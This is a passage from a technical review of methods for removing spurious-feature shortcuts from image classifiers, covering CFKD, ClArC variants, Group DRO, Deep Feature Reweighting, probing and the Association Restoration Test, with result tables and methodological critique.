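The first four datasets each have two versions. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class has this imbalance and the other is split evenly. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so the smallest groups have 8 images for training and 2 for validation. Follicles has 1,507 images and a weaker, natural correlation, in which 83% of the early follicles are small and 80% of the later ones are large.

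The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each version and then corrected it. The table gives *average group accuracy*, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, in percent. The researchers gave the correct group labels to the methods that need them. The last two rows are averages over the nine versions.

| Dataset | Original | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Deep Feature Reweighting |
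|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Hair color, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Hair color, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
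| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine versions and second on two. Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally do better than the other two. The averages support this for RR-ClArC and CFKD, but P-ClArC's advantage over Group DRO disappears on worst-group accuracy.

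Scarce data explain much of the result. Deep Feature Reweighting had only 8 images per group on most datasets, all taken from the original training set. The networks usually classified these images perfectly, so the loss was tiny and the last layer barely changed. On Follicles, the method had 93 images per group, the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, and average group accuracy rose by 10 points. Kirichenko and colleagues had far more images per group, none of which the network had trained on, so the poor results here don't contradict theirs. Group DRO had the same difficulty with memorized images. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC depend less on the network making mistakes, and CFKD adds new images that the network gets wrong.

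CFKD also had the important advantage of a teacher model trained on balanced data for the same task. Anyone who had such a model could use it instead of correcting the biased one. Delzer and Bender intended the teacher to stand in for a human expert, which is reasonable, but an expert would have had to judge thousands of pictures and would have made some mistakes.

### Inferred group labels

Because users rarely have group labels, Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels inferred by *spectral relevance analysis*, which clusters images with similar heatmaps. One cluster may contain the images where the network used the spurious feature.

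They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew most of the clusters by hand. Some clusters reflected a different property, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background color of the portraits. In the symmetric smiling set, only 6 of the 30 images assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

On these five versions, the inferred labels lowered the average result by 3 to 4 points for Deep Feature Reweighting, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, and by less than a point for Group DRO. Individual results varied much more. On Follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network. On symmetric Squares, it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, but the inferred labels were wrong for only about 3 of the 1,000 images, so they are unlikely to have caused the rise.

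### Choosing a model with two validation images

The more likely cause is how the researchers chose between models. For every method except CFKD, they picked the settings with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a group, one mistake lowers that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5. A network that recognizes only half of the images in each of two small groups still has a 1-in-16 chance of getting all four of those groups' validation images right. If the user tries a hundred settings, several bad ones may look perfect.

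For P-ClArC on asymmetric hair color, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it after layer 6. On Follicles, which has more validation images, the selected P-ClArC model reached 76.6% on the test set, but estimating the direction differently, with all other settings unchanged, would have given 81.1%. With inferred labels on Follicles, RR-ClArC's validation accuracy was practically useless for predicting its test accuracy.

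Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting have few settings, so there are fewer chances to pick a poor one that scored well by luck. CFKD avoids the small groups by using *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the class has really changed. A high value means that the classifier and the teacher respond to the same features. The measure's reliability depends on the quality of the teacher and the generated images, but it doesn't require labels for the spurious feature.

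### How strong is the evidence for CFKD?

Bender co-developed CFKD and co-wrote the April 2026 comparison. Delzer and Bender both worked on *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, the October 2025 paper that extended the method. The CFKD scores for the four symmetric sets and Follicles are the same in both papers, so the later study adds four asymmetric sets but doesn't repeat the original tests. The scores for Deep Feature Reweighting did change, from 71.9% to 63.2% on Camelyon17 and from 73.3% to 82.7% on Follicles, which is a reason for caution about the exact ranking. A test by a separate group, with human teachers, would be more convincing than further results from the developers.

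The October 2025 paper includes useful checks. On Squares, a human teacher improved the classifier, though less than the teacher model trained on unbiased data did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the benefit does not come just from having more pictures. The image generator also mattered greatly. With the paper's own generator, accuracy on Camelyon17 rose from 55.3% to 78.7%, but with three older ones it stayed the same or fell.

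CFKD's lead was smaller when the researchers trained a final layer on the fixed features of UNI, a pretrained foundation model for tissue images.

| Network on Camelyon17 | Original | Deep Feature Reweighting | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| UNI with a new final layer | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% |
| UNI with full fine-tuning | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |

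A difference of 1.6 points between CFKD and Deep Feature Reweighting may not justify the cost of generating and checking thousands of images.

The paper also claims that CFKD handles several spurious features at once well. This is plausible, because methods that balance groups soon run short of images, as with UrbanCars, whereas CFKD's generator makes several edited versions of each image, each steered toward a different feature, so one round could expose several shortcuts. But every dataset in the paper has only one designated spurious feature. The closest evidence is that CFKD still improved the classifiers when that feature had no correlation with the label, which the researchers attribute to other, unknown spurious features. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers learned more about the task from a better-trained teacher. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender listed the effect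 of several interacting features as an open question.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, much faster version. It encodes an image with a foundation model, moves the encoding along one direction and decodes it into a picture. On Squares, this produced about 48 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for the older generator. At those speeds, 4,000 images would take under two minutes instead of more than two days. The correction was less thorough, removing 77.0% of the error compared with 90.6% for the older generator.

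In this version, the teacher can also judge each direction once, from a set of before-and-after pictures, and CFKD then applies that judgment to every image edited in that direction. Bender and colleagues tried this on a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars using features from DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer. The pictures showed that the classifier relied on graffiti, a known shortcut for freight cars, and on a central view of receding railway tracks. One round of CFKD targeting the reliance on tracks raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The teacher was the paper's first author, so it is unclear how easily an outsider would have recognized the same shortcut.

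### Guiding a vision transformer with masks

Some users can describe the core feature but have no examples of the spurious one. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses such descriptions to steer vision transformers. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak. A segmentation model finds these features in the training images and marks them with a mask. Fine-tuning then encourages the network to base its decision on the marked areas.

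The method computes a heatmap that gives each part of the image a relevance r between 0 and 1. It minimizes

L = 0.8(0.5 L_in + 1.2 L_out) + 0.2 L_class,

where L_in is the average of −log r inside the mask and L_out is the average of −log(1 − r) outside it. An area outside the mask with a relevance of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum behind L_out, while one with a relevance of 0.1 adds only about 0.1. The last term, L_class, trains the network to keep the answers it already gives. Without it, the heatmaps came to match the masks closely, but accuracy dropped severely. A heatmap can therefore look right even when the classifier has become worse.

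Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned on only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. They report better accuracy on five sets of unusual images, including sketches and objects in unfamiliar positions, and the improvement extended to classes left out of the fine-tuning. The main comparison covers the original models and four other ways of guiding heatmaps, but not plain fine-tuning on the same images, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the masks rather than from further training.

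The five test sets measure general robustness and don't isolate a particular shortcut, so the results don't show whether the method would remove a response to a watermark or a skin patch. Its success would also depend on what the language model lists. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow helpful context, such as water for a duck, but on Waterbirds a mask that included the water would encourage the shortcut the user wants to remove.

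## How can one tell whether a shortcut is gone or only unused?

A user can tell whether a shortcut is gone or only unused only by testing the network with the spurious feature present. Adding the feature to test images shows whether the network's predictions depend on it. A linear probe shows whether the internal features encode it, and amplifying the spurious feature's internal signal shows whether the final layer would respond if the signal were stronger. These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

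### Why clean images are not enough

A network that mistakes every tagged car for a horse can have the same accuracy on untagged images as one that ignores tags. Heatmaps of untagged images also can't show whether a network relies on tags, because the images contain no tag to highlight.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well heatmaps reveal spurious features. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. They called a network "spurious" if adding the feature to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and "normal" if it assigned fewer than 10%.

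They then compared heatmaps with a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The table gives the results for the tag and the simplest kind of heatmap.

| Comparison | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
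| Normal network on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Heatmaps of tagged images highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, the normal network's heatmaps resembled the tag slightly more than the spurious network's did. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the network on altered images, but it doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut.

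Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the untagged images that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. The low scores in the last row do mean that the two networks' heatmaps looked fairly different. But a user who has only one network can't make this comparison, and the heatmaps of two separately trained normal networks might differ too.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some explanation methods, but it also relies on comparing spurious and normal networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes a method that combines heatmaps from a whole dataset and compares them with those of a network trained on balanced data.

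Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), people who saw only the predictions of a network that relied on a spurious feature gave it a median rating of 4. People who saw heatmaps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible spurious features. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and seen scores for how strongly the network responded to named concepts, including the spurious one.

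The researchers advise anyone using heatmaps to compute them for images that contain the suspected feature, and for the class that the feature favors.

### Three tests

| Test | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Add or change the feature in the image | Do the answers depend on the feature? | A response too weak to change the labels of the test images |
| Train a linear probe | Do the internal features encode it? | Whether the network uses what it encodes |
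| Amplify its internal signal | Would the final layer respond to a stronger signal? | Shortcuts that the chosen direction doesn't capture |

The most direct test is to change the image, as Lubana and colleagues did when they randomized cues in their experiments. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) similarly uses images in which the researchers control the evidence from the object and from the shortcut. It found that training methods reduced reliance on a shortcut most easily when the shortcut could be separated from the object.

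Recording changes in the class scores, not just the labels, makes this test more sensitive. The test still covers only the versions of the feature that the tester tries.

### Readable features are not always used

A linear probe can detect a feature that the network has never learned to use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin lesion classifier on images without an artificial microscope lens, and probed it with images in which the lens appeared mostly on melanomas. The network could not have learned a shortcut based on the lens, but the lens's share of the probe scores for 18 concepts rose as high as 12%, compared with an equal share of 5.6%.

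The probe score rose with the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test images. A probe can partly predict the lens by recognizing melanoma, so its score may reflect a correlation in the test data instead of a shortcut in the network. Rane and colleagues' own method analyzes all the concepts together, and it gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers. A simpler precaution is to train a separate probe within each class, so that it can't use the diagnosis to predict the lens.

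Probes can also miss information that the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes. They copied the activations for one shape in one image into the network as it processed another image, and checked whether the answer changed. In the middle layers, this could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though a probe could not read the count accurately from those activations. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but copying the activations had no effect. The experiment used a single network and very simple images, but it shows that probe accuracy is an unreliable measure of whether a network uses the information.

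*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the features, and that their accuracy doesn't show which direction the network uses, if any. Determining that requires changing the activations and observing the output.

### The Association Restoration Test

Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, propose a test that does this. It needs a set of images labeled for both the class and the spurious feature. For Waterbirds, the test has four steps:

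1. *Find the direction.* Within one class, such as waterbirds, subtract the average internal features of birds on land from those of birds on water. Before this, remove half of each image's component along the direction that separates the classes, so that the result reflects the background more than the bird. Scale the difference to length 1 and call it u.
2. *Check that it is reliable.* Divide the gap between the two groups' averages along u by their typical spread. Skip the class if the result is 0.5 or less, or if either group has fewer than 20 images.
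3. *Amplify the signal.* Replace each test image's features h with h + βu(u·(h − μ)), where μ is the average for the image's class. Lu and Ji set β to 2, which triples the image's deviation from the average along u.
4. *Apply the original final layer* to the changed features, and measure how far worst-group accuracy falls.

Suppose a network computes one number for the bird and one for the background. Half the waterbirds are on water, with features (1, 1), and half are on land, with features (1, −1). A positive score means "waterbird". The direction u is (0, 1), so amplification changes a waterbird on land from (1, −1) to (1, −3).

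With final-layer weights of (1, 0.5), this bird scores 0.5 before amplification and −0.5 after, so the old mistake returns. With weights of (1, 0), it scores 1 both times. A probe can't distinguish these two networks because their internal features are identical.

### What Lu and Ji found

Lu and Ji tested a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, on hair color in CelebA and on SpuCoDogs, where small dogs usually appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. On Waterbirds, a linear probe trained within each class identified the background with 85.0% accuracy before correction and 84.6% on average after it. The probe's accuracy also hardly changed on the other two datasets.

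Deep Feature Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 11.8% to 81.3%. Its probe result is expected, because the method doesn't change the features. Probe results are more informative for methods that retrain the whole network.

Even so, Lu and Ji give no probe score for a network trained on balanced data, so it isn't clear that a lower score was possible. *Representation Is Not Reliance* reports in its abstract that the visual patterns behind a shortcut remained separable even in a network trained without the biased data. Backgrounds may be easy to read from any good image features.

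The next table shows worst-group accuracy before and after amplification, calculated from the accuracies and drops that Lu and Ji report. A-NegGrad+ and A-SSD are methods for making a network forget training data, which Lu and Ji adapted to target the link between the label and the spurious feature.

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.8% → 4.5% | 36.7% → 13.9% | 33.4% → 2.0% |
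| Balanced retraining | 50.3% → 47.3% | 80.6% → 77.9% | 77.4% → 75.2% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 81.3% → 72.1% | 81.7% → 57.2% | 86.0% → 74.6% |
| Group DRO | 64.0% → 55.3% | 82.6% → 58.9% | 85.6% → 74.8% |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9% → 10.7% | 81.8% → 46.1% | 70.6% → 34.4% |
| A-SSD | 36.8% → 16.7% | 81.1% → 33.3% | 64.6% → 43.6% |

Before amplification, the last five networks were almost equally accurate on CelebA, at 80.6% to 82.6%. Amplification lowered their accuracy by 2.7 to 47.8 points. Worst-group accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

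Lu and Ji also ran a test on skin images, adding date stamps to images of melanomas more often than to the others. Deep Feature Reweighting lost 31.8 points in this test, while balanced retraining remained largely stable.

A small fall in worst-group accuracy doesn't always mean that the shortcut is weak. The original Waterbirds network lost only 7.3 points because it started at 11.8%. Lu and Ji treat a fall of more than 15 points as substantial. By that standard, JTT, a reweighting method, does well on Waterbirds with a fall of 7.1 points, but its worst-group accuracy was only 30.3% to begin with.

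Their second measure avoids this problem, but its reported results are inconsistent. It is the share of images with an unusual background that the network assigns to the class the background suggests. With only two classes, every error on these images is such an assignment, so the share can't exceed 100% minus worst-group accuracy. For Deep Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds, this limit is 27.9% after amplification, but the reported increase of 38.2 points brings the share to 55.4%. At least one of the reported figures must be wrong. Several other entries also exceed the limit, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

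### What training again buys and costs

As a control, Lu and Ji trained the balanced retraining network on group-balanced data, starting from ImageNet weights instead of the biased network. It had never learned the shortcut from the biased data, so there was little for the test to restore, and its worst-group accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 points on each dataset.

The value of this stability depends on the task. On Waterbirds, the control's worst-group accuracy was 31 points below Deep Feature Reweighting's before amplification and still 25 points below it afterward. On CelebA, the two were almost equal before amplification, but the control was about 21 points ahead afterward. On SpuCoDogs, the control was 9 points behind before amplification and level afterward.

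Training again also requires enough balanced data to learn the whole task, and Lu and Ji do not explain how they balanced theirs. If they cut every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest, only 224 images would have remained, which might explain the low accuracy.

A worst-group accuracy of 50.3% is far below the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues' network reached when trained on balanced backgrounds. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) also found that simply balancing the groups matched the best methods of the time.

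Lu and Ji's other Waterbirds networks also had low worst-group accuracy, at 11.8% for ordinary training and 64.0% for Group DRO, even though they chose each network by its worst-group accuracy on validation images. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report 75.8% and 91.0% for the same two methods, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The large accuracy loss from retraining on Waterbirds may therefore be due more to Lu and Ji's training settings than to retraining itself.

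Experiments on making a network forget a class provide related evidence. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* by Ding and colleagues (2026), a CIFAR-10 network retrained without one class never recognized images of that class. The original network still recognized 47.7% of them on average after full fine-tuning on the other nine classes, with large variation between runs. Refitting only the final layer reduced recognition to 0% but left the internal features unchanged, so output accuracy could not distinguish this network from the retrained one.

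### How much does restoration prove?

The Association Restoration Test addresses the objection that a network may not use the features that can be read from it, because the test runs the changed features through the original final layer. But it chooses the direction for each test image by the image's true label, which a deployed network doesn't have. When Lu and Ji used the predicted label instead, the effect was smaller but did not disappear. The average fall shrank from 16.5 to 13.2 points on Waterbirds, from 32.2 to 25.5 on CelebA and from 28.3 to 18.5 on SpuCoDogs.

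The choice of strength matters more. On CelebA, the average fall was 4.2 points with β at 0.25 and 32.2 points with β at 2. Tripling a signal may create features that no real photograph would produce, and Lu and Ji did not check whether their results predict errors on photographs with unusually strong cues.

Amplification may also move rare images much farther than common ones. If 95% of the waterbirds in the labeled set are on water, the class average is close to the average for those images, so the average waterbird on land moves 19 times as far as the average waterbird on water.

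*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) recommends that tests of forgetting add as little information to the model as possible. By that principle, results at several strengths, starting with weak ones, would be more convincing than a single result at β = 2.

The test may also disturb the core feature. Removing all of the class component in step 1, instead of half, reduced the average fall on CelebA from 32.2 points to 1.9. The shortcut may lie mostly along the direction that separates the classes, which is plausible because the final layer has to use that direction. Alternatively, much of the 32.2-point fall may have come from changing the evidence about hair color.

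Lu and Ji's comparisons favor the first explanation. Amplifying the class direction lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 24.0 points but increased shortcut-following errors by only 1.5 points. Amplifying the test's own direction increased those errors by 17.6 points. This suggests that the test's direction affects the shortcut specifically, although the evidence relies on the measure with the inconsistent entries.

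Amplifying random directions lowered worst-group accuracy by at most 0.2 points on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically captures only about 2% of an image's deviation from the average, so amplifying it barely changes the features.

A network can also pass the test while its internal features still contain the shortcut. Lu and Ji refitted the final layer of the A-NegGrad+ network on both unchanged and amplified features. On CelebA, amplification no longer lowered worst-group accuracy, but accuracy on the unchanged features fell from 81.8% to 50.6%. They also caution that a nonlinear method might restore a shortcut that their test cannot.
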